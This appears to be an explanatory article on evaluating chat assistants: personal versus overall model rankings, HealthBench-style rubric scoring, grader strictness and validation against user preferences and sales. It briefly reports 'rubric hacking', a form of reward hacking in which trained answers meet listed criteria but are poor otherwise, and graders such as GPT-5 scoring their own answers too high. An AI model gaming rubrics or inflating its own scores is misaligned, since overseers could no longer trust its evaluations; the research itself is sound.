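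They ranked the models in two ways. The *Elo* method, which comes from chess, starts every model with the same rating and moves points from the loser to the winner after each vote, with more points for a surprising win. The *Bradley–Terry* method uses all the votes at once to estimate the model strengths that make the observed wins most likely.

Personal rankings had an average correlation with the overall ranking of 0.43 using Elo, but only 0.04 using Bradley–Terry. Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that the overall ranking is misleading for most people.

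Much of this could be noise, because 25 votes give little information about 20 models. The users had an average of 59 different queries each. If they cast roughly as many votes, a typical user saw each model about six times, and a win rate from six comparisons has a standard error of about 20 percentage points.

If all users had identical tastes and the models' true win rates had a standard deviation of 14 points, the reliability of a personal win rate would be 0.14² / (0.14² + 0.20²), or about one third. The correlation between personal and true win rates would be the square root of that, about 0.57. For someone with 25 votes, the correlation would be about 0.40. A few heavy voters pull the average up to 59 votes, so most of the 115 people probably cast fewer.

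The observed Elo correlation of 0.43 is therefore about what could occur if users had identical tastes, so it does not show that people disagree about which models are best. The 14-point spread is an assumption, however, and a wider spread would leave more room for real differences between users.

Noise affects the Bradley–Terry method more. If a model wins every comparison with one user, its most likely strength is infinite, and this happens easily when the user has seen the model only two or three times. The software then returns some large number, which may depend on details of the calculation. Even so, a model that wins every time should rank above one that loses every time, so noise alone does not easily explain an average of 0.04. Elo scores from the same votes showed a clear link, so the near-zero figure probably reflects how the Bradley–Terry method handled such sparse data more than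 it reflects people's tastes.

The researchers' confidence intervals do not settle the matter. They show how much the average correlation might change with a different group of users, not how much each person's ranking might change with a different set of votes. Two other checks would help:

- Split each person's votes in half at random and rank the models from each half. If a person's two rankings resemble each other more than they resemble other people's, the person has stable tastes of their own.
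- Simulate votes from 115 people who all share the overall ranking, using the same pairs of models that the real people saw. If the simulated correlations match the real ones, the data contain no evidence of personal differences.

Gârbacea and colleagues report neither. They do show that the topics and writing style of a person's queries help predict that person's ratings of the models. Predictions based on these had 35% less error for Elo and 12% less for Bradley–Terry than predicting the average. This would be evidence of real differences between people, because noise is unpredictable. But they tested the predictions on only 18 people and chose the prediction program's design by its accuracy on those same 18, which makes the improvement look larger than it is.

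### Differences between groups of users

Ranking models for each person requires many votes from that person, and most people vote only a few times. In Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* (2025), a ranking based on votes from people using the company's chat application, about 60% of participants voted three times or fewer. The application occasionally interrupts a conversation to show an answer from a second model beside one from the model in use, without naming either. Users can decline the comparison before they see the answers, so they are less likely to skip only the comparisons they find hard.

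Votes from many people can still reveal differences between groups. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) collected conversations from 23,404 people in the United States and Britain, recruited across 22 demographic groups, and had them compare 28 models. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first overall with a probability of 95.6%, but some models below it shifted substantially in rank between age groups. Preferences differed more by age than by any other characteristic the study examined.

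This matters when a ranking's voters are not typical. On SEAL Showdown, only 7.4% of users were 55 or older, and 88.6% had a college degree. If older people prefer different models, the ranking will barely reflect that. The study of 28 models weighted its results to match census data, which corrects for demographics but not for any other differences between people who join research panels and people who don't.

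The question people are asked also affects how much they appear to disagree. When participants compared two models, 65% of comparisons on trust, ethics and safety were ties, compared with only 10% when they chose an overall winner. An ordinary conversation may give users little evidence about a model's ethics, even when they know which answers they liked.

Votes and dislikes can also give opposite impressions of whether users like long answers. On SEAL Showdown, answers 2,000 tokens (pieces of words) longer than their rivals won 67% of the time, and answers 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. In *UXBench*, the most common reason given for a bad answer, at 34%, was that it was too wordy or repetitive. Voters may favour the longer answer when they can see that the shorter one left something out, while someone with a single long answer may notice only how much there is to read. The two groups also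 differed in language and in what they asked for.

Scale AI adjusts its ranking for length, formatting and loading time, which moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth. The adjustment helps if users mistake length for quality, but if they just like longer answers, it makes the ranking reflect their preferences less accurately.

### What logs leave out

The largest gap in feedback data is the people who rarely or never give any. In *UXBench Pro*, 65.6% of users left little or no feedback over 30 days. *UXBench Pro* used a trained judge to estimate whether these users would prefer answers that the assistant had adapted to their profile. The adapted answer won 39.5% of comparisons for them, compared with 62.8% for users who gave a lot of feedback, mostly a mix of positive and negative.

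If these estimates are right, a company that relied on the users who give the most feedback would adapt its answers in ways most people dislike. But the estimates come from a model, and silent users have left almost no feedback to check them against. People who agree to share their logs may also differ from other users.

Logs also rarely show why a user liked or disliked an answer. To explain the bad answers in *UXBench*, the team had Claude Opus 4.7 label each one, then checked and grouped the labels. The 34% for wordiness is therefore based on a language model's judgment of why users were unhappy. Users' written complaints are better evidence, and researchers have built checklists from them, but the *UXBench* team found only 199 in 40,000 sessions.

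It can even be unclear which message a reaction is about. Han and colleagues point out that a heart on the last message of a long conversation may be a response to an earlier chatbot message or to the whole conversation. In their reward model, they nevertheless count it as feedback on the last message.

Finally, logs record users' reactions only to the answers they received, so a person or a model has to judge a new model's answers in the user's place. In *UXBench*, the trained model did this for 4,900 requests where the original answer had failed. It judged 57.1% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers satisfactory, the highest share of any model, and 37.1% of GPT-5.1's.

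The team had two other graders, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, compare answers from GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 500 of the requests. GPT-5.2 chose GPT-5.1's answer in 80.6% of cases, while Gemini 3.1 Pro chose its own in 83.8%. The people who made the requests never saw either answer, so their feedback can't be used to tell which grader was closer to what they would have chosen.

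## How a rubric turns a conversation into a score

Developers often test a new model before users have reacted to its answers by having an automated grader mark the answers against a rubric. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *analytic* rubrics, which score a few broad qualities such as clarity, from *atomic* rubrics, which break the judgement into yes-or-no statements such as "gives the correct dose". The best-known atomic rubrics for health advice are those of HealthBench, a test OpenAI published in 2025.

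### HealthBench's scoring formula

HealthBench has 5,000 conversations, some with laypeople and some with health professionals. For these, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 different criteria. The scoring has four steps:

1. Physicians write criteria for a conversation that ends with a user's message.
2. Each criterion gets a number of points between −10 and +10, but never 0. Negative points are for things an answer should not do.
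3. The model under test answers the message, and an automated grader marks each criterion as met or not met.
4. A program adds up the points for the criteria that the answer met and divides by the most points an answer could earn.

*Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) restates the official formula. If criterion j of conversation i is worth wᵢⱼ points, and zᵢⱼ is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 otherwise, the answer's score is

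sᵢ = (sum of wᵢⱼ × zᵢⱼ over all criteria) / (sum of wᵢⱼ over criteria with positive points)

The model's overall score is the average of sᵢ over all conversations, limited to the range from 0 to 1 and multiplied by 100.

In *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025) give an example from a test of their own company's medical assistant. A clinician wrote that a patient with haemophilia had falling blood pressure and a joint bleed that wasn't stopping.

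| Criterion | Points | Met? | Earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call for help in the first one or two sentences | +10 | No | 0 |
| Fails to direct the user to emergency help | −10 | Yes | −10 |
| Mentions giving fluids to support blood pressure | +7 | Yes | +7 |
| Recommends replacing the missing clotting factor and gives a specific dose | +8 | No | 0 |

The answer earned −3 points out of a possible 25, a score of −0.12. The official formula keeps this negative score in the average, while Ravichandran and colleagues' version raises it to 0 first. If a second answer scored 0.52, the average would be 0.20 by the official formula and 0.26 by theirs. Published HealthBench scores are therefore not always comparable, especially on hard conversations, where low scores are common.

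### What the writer guesses and leaves out

The physicians who write criteria have to guess what the user needs. The clinician's message doesn't say where the patient is, so the first criterion allows for several kinds of help, including an ambulance, intensive care staff and a hospital's rapid response team. But the clinician may already have called for help and want only the dose. An answer that covered fluids and the exact dose but didn't mention calling for help would score 5 out of 25, while one that said only "call for help" would score 10.

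In another of Ravichandran and colleagues' examples, a user demanded a single cause for a headache and refused to give more information. The assistant said it couldn't make a diagnosis, listed some possible causes and recommended seeing a professional. The response scored 10 out of 10. Most doctors would probably approve of it, and a user's wishes are not always the right standard for medical advice. But the score doesn't show that the user didn't get the single cause they asked for.

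A rubric can also omit something that matters to the user. *Many Voices, One Reward* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls such omissions "dimensional blind spots" and gives the example of a request to analyse the investment strategy and history of every company on the NASDAQ stock exchange. A language model wrote a rubric that gave points for listing all the companies, describing each one's strategy and organising the information clearly. The answer that the paper presents as passing this rubric says a little about Apple, Amazon and other companies in turn, but doesn't mention that covering thousands of companies in one answer is impractical. Training a model on such a rubric can lead to what the paper calls "rubric hacking", a form of reward hacking in which answers meet the listed criteria but are poor in other ways.

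To fix this, they have the language model write criteria in five roles, including a user, a subject expert and a teacher. The combined rubric for the NASDAQ question gives credit for saying that the task is too large and suggesting a way to narrow it. Such an answer may well be more useful, but no real user compared the two answers, and the "user" criteria came from a model prompted to play that role.

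Longer rubrics leave out less but may reward answers for covering everything. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese medical test with 2,500 cases and 30 criteria for each. Physicians answered 285 of the cases, and other physicians found that the answers met only 34% of the criteria on average. Eleven language models averaged between 40% and 52% on the full test, even though the automated grader that scored them was stricter than physicians.

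The physicians may have written hurried answers, and many in the pool were still in training. A doctor may also leave out information because a particular patient doesn't need it, and a rubric with 30 equally weighted criteria gives no credit for that. A user who wanted the doctor's shorter answer would disagree with the score even if the grader marked every criterion correctly.

Adding up the criteria can also hide which ones an answer met. The models in *ClinConsensus* met 60% of general criteria, such as those on communication and disclaimers, but only 39% of criteria about the particular case. The paper therefore also reports a score that gives no credit to answers meeting fewer than 10 of the 30 criteria, so that a model can't accumulate credit from answers that each get only a few things right. However, two answers that each meet 12 criteria still score the same, even if one lacks the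 only thing the user asked about.

### Points that someone else has set

Suppose a parent asks how much of a medicine to give a child and wants a short reply. A rubric gives points for the correct dose, warning signs, advice to see a doctor, and brevity. Answer A is thorough but long, while Answer B is short and doesn't mention seeing a doctor.

| Criterion | Rubric's points | Parent's points | Answer A | Answer B |
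|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct dose | 7 | 7 | Met | Met |
| Warning signs | 5 | 5 | Met | Met |
| Advice to see a doctor | 5 | 5 | Met | Not met |
| Brevity | 3 | 8 | Not met | Met |
| **Score with the rubric's points** | | | 17 of 20 (85%) | 15 of 20 (75%) |
| **Score with the parent's points** | | | 17 of 25 (68%) | 20 of 25 (80%) |

A wins with the rubric's points, but B wins if the parent values brevity at 8 points instead of 3. Both answers give the dose and the warning signs, so the order depends only on whether brevity is worth more than the 5 points for advice to see a doctor. A grader could mark all eight boxes correctly and still give the higher score to the answer the parent likes less.

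The number of criteria on a subject also affects its weight. In the haemophilia rubric, an answer that never mentions emergency help misses out on 10 points and has another 10 deducted, which lowers its score by 20 points when the maximum is 25. In the combined NASDAQ rubric, three criteria with slightly different wording give points for recognising that the task is too large or for offering an alternative, and together they account for 9 of the 25 points. Fu and colleagues remove only exact duplicates, arguing that a concern raised in several roles may be especially important. But the same model plays all the roles, so the repetition may instead reflect the model's tendencies.

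### When a rubric leaves the winner open

Many rubrics list criteria without saying how much each is worth. *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test of health assistants for patients, gives only partial guidance. It tells the grader to weight failures to deliver critical health information "more heavily", without giving a number, and to consider whether brevity suits the situation. The grader has to decide how much to mark down a long but complete answer.

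Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, state the problem formally. For each criterion k, let xₖ be +1 if answer A does better, −1 if B does better and 0 if they are equal. If criterion k has weight wₖ, the difference between the answers is

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

where d is the number of criteria. A wins if the sum is positive and B wins if it is negative. When the rubric doesn't restrict the weights beyond requiring each to be positive, an answer wins under every permitted set of weights only if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Economists call this *Pareto dominance*. In the parent's case, the values of x are 0, 0, +1 and −1, so the sum is the weight of advice to see a doctor minus the weight of brevity. Without weights, neither answer wins.

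A grader that picks a winner anyway has added its own trade-off. Pan and colleagues call this "silent value completion" when the grader doesn't state the trade-off. The term describes the verdict, not how the model reached it.

To measure how often this happens, they generated pairs of short answers to simple tasks, such as arithmetic and unit conversion, and used a program to check them against five criteria, including correctness, completeness and concision. They then gave six language models only the result for each criterion, so that the models couldn't misread the answers. They told the models not to pick a winner when criteria conflicted, and specifically not to choose the answer that won on more criteria.

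All six models correctly judged every pair without a conflict. On the 1,345 pairs with a conflict, they still picked a winner between 9% and 81% of the time, depending on the model. In 577 cases, a model chose the same answer after the researchers swapped the order of the two answers, and that answer always won on more criteria. In effect, these models gave all the criteria equal weight, which the instructions prohibited.

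The six models answered without reasoning step by step. In a related test with reasoning switched on, models broke the rule in only 2 of 9,720 judgements. Reasoning helps a model follow a stated rule, but it can't supply weights that the rubric's writer left out. When GPT-6.1-sol, a more capable OpenAI model, read the answers themselves with no rule for trade-offs, it picked a winner in 176 of 400 judgements on conflicting pairs. In 119 of those judgements (30% of the 400), it didn't state the trade-off it had made. When given a rule against picking a winner in a conflict, it picked none. The required reply format also changed, so the rule may not account for the whole difference.

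HealthBench avoids open verdicts because it gives points for every criterion. Its results then depend on whether users would have given the same points.

Other evidence suggests that weights may matter less than these tests imply. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, participants compared two models on four broad criteria and also chose an overall winner. Pan and colleagues reanalysed 30,425 of these comparisons. In 78% of them, one model was at least as good on all four criteria and better on at least one, so any positive weights would have given the same winner. When one model won more criteria than the other and the participant chose an overall winner, the participant chose the model that had won fewer criteria only 1.9% of the time.

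The halo effect may make this match look better than it is. Narrow criteria, such as a word limit and a list of warning signs, probably conflict with each other more often than broad ones do. Still, weights rarely changed the result when people marked the criteria themselves.

Using another person's marks made a much larger difference. Pan and colleagues also used MultiPref, a dataset in which four raters judged each pair of answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, then overall. They took 2,707 comparisons in which one answer dominated on a rater's own marks and one answer, not always the same one, dominated on the average marks of the other three raters. The rater's overall choice went against their own marks in 0.6% of these comparisons and against the others' average marks in 28.8%. The weights given to the criteria can't explain this gap, because one answer dominated whichever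 marks were used. The MultiPref raters hadn't taken part in the conversations, but users could disagree with a grader's marks in the same way.

### How the grader reads the criteria

A criterion that looks clear can still leave room for interpretation. One criterion in the headache example required the assistant to answer the question and recommend professional advice. The published explanation for marking it as met covers only the recommendation. Another grader might have decided that listing possible causes didn't answer a request for a single cause. A grader might also accept a 120-word message to a landlord as "short" even though the tenant and her landlord normally exchange two-line texts.

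Graders also differ in strictness. On the same 82,500 decisions in *ClinConsensus*, GPT-5.1 marked 37% of criteria as met, while two groups of physicians marked 51% and 54%. Strictness affects scores more than rankings. GPT-5.1 and a grader that Zheng, Li and colleagues trained on physicians' marks agreed on four of the top five models.

Human raters may follow conventions that the written criteria don't mention. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared scores from three language models and Jev, a program that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers, with human scores for essays, dialogues and chatbot replies. On six of seven collections with graded levels, all four automated graders gave lower average scores than people did. The gap was largest for essays by English learners, where 36% of the human scores were in the top two levels, compared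 with at most about 4% of each automated grader's scores. The human raters may have shared an understanding of how good a learner's essay had to be to reach those levels.

Rao and Callison-Burch call this explanation exploratory because they based it on the graders' mistakes. Perplexity's Decider, a second program of the same type as Jev, used the same written criteria and matched the human essay scores about as well as the raters matched one another. Unstated conventions therefore don't prevent every grader from matching people, although the Decider may have learned similar conventions in training.

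Some graders also favour their own answers. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) first tested this with programming problems, where running a program shows whether it passes each test. They treated each test as a criterion and had 12 language models predict which tests the programs would pass. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to mark a failed test as passed when it had written the program itself as when an unrelated model had written it.

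The 20-fold figure is a ratio between two low error rates, since GPT-5 marked 97% of all the tests correctly. The figure could also reflect how hard it is to spot mistakes in a strong model's programs. When Pombal and colleagues compared problems of similar difficulty, the ratio ranged from 7 to 15 in three of four groups and was zero in the easiest group. For 10 of the other 11 models, the overall ratio was between 0.8 and 2.2, where 1 means no self-preference.

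On HealthBench, Pombal and colleagues compared each grader's marks with the majority vote of five language models. After they adjusted for each grader's general strictness, GPT-5 scored its own answers about 4.6 points too high on a 100-point scale, and the small model Gemma 3 4B scored its own nearly 11 points too high. Llama 4 Maverick showed no such bias. The vote can be wrong, and GPT-5 may have correctly given its own answers credit for some things that the five models missed. The programming results are stronger evidence because they don't depend on other models' judgments.

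On HealthBench, graders showed more self-preference on criteria about communication than on criteria about accuracy. Users are likely to differ over communication too, so a grader that gives higher scores to its own style could easily disagree with them. In tests with simple instructions that a program could check, a majority vote among models from different companies reduced self-preference but didn't remove it.

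### What HealthBench's validation covers

OpenAI tested HealthBench's automated grader, GPT-4.1, against 60,896 marks by 186 physicians on whether answers met particular criteria. The grader matched the physicians' marks with a *macro F1* of 0.709, about as well as physicians matched one another. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed the same data in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*.

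F1 combines the share of the physicians' "met" marks that the grader also gave with the share of the grader's "met" marks that the physicians also gave. Macro F1 averages this score with the equivalent score for "not met". A perfect grader would score 1. Physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met, so a grader that marked everything as met would score about 0.44.

This is good evidence that GPT-4.1 can mark answers in place of a physician, at least on the criteria tested. But the test covered only 34 criteria that recur across many conversations, which leaves out most of the benchmark's criteria. It also didn't check whether physicians had chosen the right criteria or given them the right points, and no patient or other user said which answer they preferred. Even a macro F1 of 1 would therefore show only that the grader marks as physicians do.

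Physicians disagreed about whether the answer met the criterion in 22.5% of cases. For part of the data, physicians had separately decided as a group what kind of uncertainty each conversation involved. In that part, the disagreement rate was 28.0% when information was missing or the wording was ambiguous, 13.4% when the only uncertainty was in the medicine itself, and 13.2% when there was no uncertainty.

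The person who asked could often have supplied the missing information or explained what they meant. But the type of uncertainty accounts for only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so asking users would probably settle only some of these cases. Borgohain and Mariathas couldn't tell how much of the remaining variation came from individual physicians being inconsistent, because no physician marked the same case twice.

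## Rubric scores tested against preferences and outcomes

HealthBench's validation tested only how a grader marks the criteria. Four other studies compared rubric scores with a standard from outside the rubric. In two of them, the standard had little or no clear connection with the person asking, and in the other two it came from people who had taken part in the conversations.

### Legal answers made to be better or worse

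*JUDGMENTBENCH* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared rubric scores with pairwise choices on 30 legal tasks, such as analysing a court order or drafting questions for a first meeting with a client. The tasks came from a private test set that former lawyers at large firms wrote for Harvey, a legal AI company. Legal experts wrote a separate rubric for each task, and others reviewed it. Each rubric gave points for things an answer should contain and deducted points for faults such as invented facts.

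Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the answers. The researchers prompted it to produce work that was "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" on six qualities, including depth of analysis, completeness and nuance, and treated these levels as the true order of quality. The 51 practising lawyers who judged the answers were outside raters, since the tasks were hypothetical and no user had asked for the answers. The experiment therefore tests which method better detects a difference that the researchers created, much like Google's experiments with deliberately worsened search results.

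For each task, a lawyer saw one answer from each level and either scored all three with the rubric or chose the better answer in each of the three possible pairs. For each task, the researchers then averaged the rubric scores at each level and used the Bradley–Terry method to estimate each level's strength from the pairwise choices.

Over the 30 tasks, Spearman's correlation between the resulting order of the three levels and the intended one averaged 0.908 for pairwise choices and 0.150 for rubric scores. The correlation is 1 when all three levels are in the right order, 0.5 when two neighbouring levels are swapped, and −1 when the order is reversed. Random orders would average 0. Pairwise choices were also quicker, with a median of 1.9 minutes each compared with 4.7 for a rubric score.

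Pairwise choices and rubric scores differed much less on single judgements. Lawyers chose the answer from the higher level in 66.9% of pairs, and gave it the higher rubric score in 54.2% (counting ties as half). They made about 17 pairwise choices for each pair of levels on each task. If judgements are independent, a majority of 17 will be right about 93% of the time when each judgement has a 66.9% chance of being right, but only about 64% of the time when that chance is 54.2%. Pooling therefore turned a 13-point gap into the difference between a nearly perfect ranking and a poor one.

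The rubrics separated the levels badly because answers from two different levels earned the same points in about three quarters of comparisons on a single criterion. For example, an adequate answer and an excellent one can both earn the point for mentioning a filing deadline.

Deductions caused a further problem when GPT-5.4 applied the rubrics. The average points earned rose from 9.4 for "intermediate" answers to 10.3 for "excellent" ones, but the average deduction rose from 1.9 to 3.0, so the "excellent" answers had the lowest average total. When the researchers ignored deductions, GPT-5.4 scored the "excellent" level above the "intermediate" one on 83% of tasks instead of 37%. Ignoring deductions made little difference to the lawyers' scores.

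### Quality or length

The answer from the higher intended quality level was also the longer one in 99.3% of pairs, and "excellent" answers were typically twice as long as "intermediate" ones. A program that always chose the longer answer would have done far better than the lawyers. Claude Opus 4.8's 89% rate of choosing the higher-level answer is therefore weak evidence that it judges legal work better than lawyers do.

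To test the effect of length, Yang and colleagues had 12 of the lawyers judge 300 of their pairs again. The "excellent" answers were unchanged, but Claude had rewritten the weaker ones, which had been shorter, to be longer by about the same amount. The lawyers chose the "excellent" answer in 43.7% of the pairs, down from 70.3%.

A simple model separates length from everything else. Let L be the advantage of being longer and Q the advantage of being the "excellent" answer for any other reason. If being shorter costs the "excellent" answer as much as being longer had helped it, then

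0.703 = 0.5 + Q + L  and  0.437 = 0.5 + Q − L

which gives L = 0.133 and Q = 0.070. Length would account for about two thirds of the original advantage, and with answers of equal length the lawyers would choose the "excellent" one about 57% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 51% to 63%. That is close to the 54.2% for rubric scores, although longer answers may have earned extra rubric points too.

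The model can't show that the lawyers were biased, because a longer legal answer may cover more exceptions, and rewriting an answer to reach a word count may change its quality in other ways. But the reversal and the pattern by experience both make it hard to treat the intended order as the true one. Lawyers with four to seven years in practice chose the higher-level answer 74% of the time, compared with 56% for those with 20 years or more. The senior lawyers may have judged carelessly, or they may have seen that some of the longer answers weren't better.

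### Preference labels and the rubric gap

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses preference labels rather than quality differences created by researchers. It contains 1,147 pairs of answers to requests about coding, science, safety and general topics, with the answer people preferred labeled in each pair. Nine annotators, including doctoral students, wrote criteria without seeing the answers. For each request, two annotators worked separately, and a senior reviewer merged their lists into one rubric of two to ten yes-or-no questions.

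The researchers had several language models choose the better answer in three ways: without a rubric, with a rubric that the model wrote itself, and with the annotators' rubric.

| Grader | No rubric | Its own rubric | Annotators' rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
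| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

The scores in the first column are low, given that guessing would be right 50% of the time, but the researchers chose difficult pairs on purpose. Among other tests, they kept pairs in which the rejected answer was at least one and a half times as long as the preferred one, had better formatting or sounded more confident. A grader that relies on longer answers usually being better would do badly on these pairs. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how often these models match people on ordinary pairs.

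Comparing the second and third columns is more informative because they use the same grader and pairs. Models gained little from writing their own rubrics, apart from DeepSeek, but gained 22 to 28 points from the annotators' rubrics. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy stayed near 57% even when it used more computing to generate more rubrics for each request. It reached 75% with only two criteria picked at random from the annotators' rubric, and 85% with eight.

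A smaller experiment swapped the graders as well as the rubrics. Two people and Gemini judged 100 of the pairs.

| | With the annotators' rubric | With Gemini's rubric |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92% | 61% |
| Gemini | 83% | 54% |

Changing the rubric made a difference of about 30 points for both, while changing who applied it made a difference of less than 10. This is good evidence that the criteria mattered more than the skill of the person or model applying them. However, the experiment didn't test how well people judge without a rubric. If people would have been right 90% of the time without one, the annotators' rubric hardly helped them and Gemini's misled them.

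Gemini had difficulty with the annotators' rubrics partly because it didn't prioritize among the criteria. One request called for a real National Football League quarterback and a screenplay format. Gemini marked both answers as failing the quarterback requirement, then chose the one that met four of the five criteria. As in the tests of conflicting criteria described earlier, it chose by the number of criteria met rather than their importance.

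### Whose preferences the labels record

The pairs in *RubricBench* came from three earlier collections, HelpSteer3, PPE and RewardBench 2. Zhang and colleagues call the labels human preferences, but they don't say who gave them, and they don't report separate results for labels given by the people who asked the questions and labels given by outsiders. An accuracy of 85% therefore doesn't measure how often a grader with a good rubric would agree with users.

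Some of the labels almost certainly differ from what the user wanted. In one of the safety examples, a user asked for a gory, fetishistic description of a named pop singer's body, and the response labelled as better was a refusal. The annotators' rubric credits a correct refusal, while the model's rubric credits providing the requested details. On the safety pairs, Gemini 3 Flash matched the labels 25% of the time with its own rubric and 91% of the time with the annotators'. The developer and society have good reasons to prefer the refusal, but the user doesn't necessarily share them. The improvement therefore shows that a rubric can convey a policy to a grader, not that it helps the grader predict what the user would choose.

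Safety pairs make up only 7% of the collection, and without them the gap between Gemini 3 Flash's two kinds of rubric would still be about 24 points. But the same question arises in ordinary requests. One user typed "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings" without giving an interest rate. In one answer the assistant asked for the rate, and in the other it assumed 3% and worked out a figure. The annotators' rubric requires the assistant to ask, so it favours the first answer. A user who wanted a rough idea might well have preferred the second, particularly if it made the assumption clear.

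Depending on how they were generated, the models' rubrics contained 26% to 54% of the annotators' criteria, and 54% to 76% of the models' own criteria matched none of the annotators'. Zhang and colleagues call these unmatched criteria hallucinations. Some were clearly irrelevant, such as a requirement to use a particular software library that nobody had asked for, but others might have mattered to the user even though the annotators hadn't thought of them.

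### Satisfaction predicted from narrower questions

Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues (2024) tested a rubric against ratings from the people who had the conversations in *LLM-RUBRIC*. Thirteen professional annotators talked to three assistants about Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, and rated their own conversations, 223 in all. They count as users only in the limited sense that participants who act out a situation do, because the topics came from other people's Bing searches and the annotators probably had no Azure problem of their own to solve.

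The rubric had eight questions on qualities such as naturalness, conciseness and whether the assistant cited suitable sources, and a ninth on how satisfied the user would be, from 1 to 4. The method has three steps:

1. A language model, GPT-3.5, reads the conversation and answers each question separately. The researchers record the probability it gives to each possible answer, so a model that hesitates between 2 and 3 provides more information than a single number would.
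2. A small neural network takes all these probabilities and predicts how one particular judge would answer. Some of its weights are the same for every judge and others belong to that judge alone, so it can learn that one person rarely gives a 4 or that another dislikes long answers.
3. The predicted rating is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probabilities that the network gives them.

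The researchers trained the network on 741 ratings that 24 judges gave to 250 conversations between an assistant and a simulated user. The judges had taken no part in those conversations. Thirteen of them later rated their own conversations, so the network's training data already included information about how each of the 13 used the scale.

| Prediction of the user's satisfaction | Typical error | Correlation with the user |
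|---|---|---|
| The same average rating every time | 0.82 | – |
| GPT-3.5 asked directly (most probable answer) | 1.19 | 0.11 |
| GPT-3.5 asked directly (average of its answers) | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| Network using only the satisfaction question | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| Network using all nine questions | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Network also given the user's own answers to the eight questions | 0.29 | 0.72 |

The typical error is the root mean squared error, which gives extra weight to large errors. Asking the model directly whether the user was satisfied produced larger errors than giving every conversation the same rating. Using all nine questions and the network produced about half the error of that constant rating.

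However, the halved error is hard to reconcile with the correlation. When ratings have a standard deviation of s, predictions that correlate with them at r can't have a typical error below s × √(1 − r²). For the simulated conversations, the constant guess had an error of 0.82, roughly the standard deviation. The network's correlation was 0.40, so its error should have been at least 0.75, but the reported error is 0.40. The correlation and the error can't both be right if they describe the same ratings. For the real conversations, they could both be right only if the ratings varied much less than in training and had a very different average. The correlation of 0.35 is the more cautious guide, and it is similar to what three crowd workers achieved on the role-played chats with empathetic chatbots.

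The improvement over asking directly still seems real, and it depended on using both the full set of nine questions and an adjustment for individual judges. The correlation was 0.20 with all nine questions but no adjustment, and 0.21 with the adjustment but only the satisfaction question. A developer who fits such a network to a group of raters and then applies it to strangers should expect a correlation closer to these lower figures, because the network has no information about how a new user's standards differ.

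Most of the error came from GPT-3.5's poor predictions of how users would answer the eight questions. Its estimates for redundancy, conciseness and efficiency had correlations of only 0.03 to 0.06 with users' answers. When the network received the user's own answers instead (last row of the table), the correlation doubled to 0.72. It was still 0.58 without any adjustment for individual judges. So the rubric covered much of what made these users satisfied, and people combined the qualities in fairly similar ways, though a halo effect may account for part of the 0.72.

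Each simulated conversation had about three judges, so a judge's satisfaction rating can be compared with other people's marks as well as their own. With the same weights for everyone, predictions based on a judge's own answers to the eight questions had a correlation of 0.48 with that judge's satisfaction rating, compared with 0.36 for predictions based on the other judges' answers. The MultiPref raters' choices also followed their own marks more closely than other people's.

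GPT-3.5 is an old model, and a current one would probably answer the narrower questions better. The results also seem sensitive to small changes. Removing the question about whether the assistant cited any sources reduced the correlation from 0.35 to 0.08, lower than with the satisfaction question alone. Removing one of nine questions shouldn't reduce it that much, so part of the drop may be due to chance variation in training a network on only 741 ratings.

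### Scores and sales

*Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a rubric against what customers did on a large Chinese matchmaking platform, where parents look for partners for their adult children. A consultant chats with a parent and tries to sell a subscription, which costs from 469 yuan for a month to 1,688 yuan for a year.

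The main sample was 60 conversations with human consultants, 25 of which ended in a payment. Claude Opus 4.6 scored each conversation from 1 to 5 on seven qualities. The table shows how strongly some of these scores and their combinations correlated with a sale.

| Score | Spearman correlation with a sale |
|---|---|
| Finding out what the customer needs | 0.37 |
| Pacing (judging when to press on and when to wait) | 0.35 |
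| Remembering what the customer said | 0.02 |
| All seven qualities, weighted equally | 0.27 |
| All seven, with pacing at 40% and memory at zero | 0.35 |

The equally weighted total predicted sales less well than either of the two best qualities alone, because it included qualities that had little to do with sales. The researchers then gave more weight to the qualities associated with sales, which raised the correlation to 0.35, still slightly below that of the best single quality. They chose the new weights using the same 60 conversations, and they acknowledge that the weights need testing on other data.

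With only 60 conversations, these correlations are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.13 to 0.57 for the highest correlation and from about 0.02 to 0.49 for the one with equal weights. The study therefore offers some evidence that certain qualities matter more than others for sales, but very little about the best weights.

Chen and colleagues argue that memory had no correlation with sales because it is irrelevant to making a sale. But the reason may be that human consultants rarely forget what a customer has just told them. If nearly all consultants score well on memory, their scores can't explain why only some made a sale, even if a forgetful assistant would lose customers.

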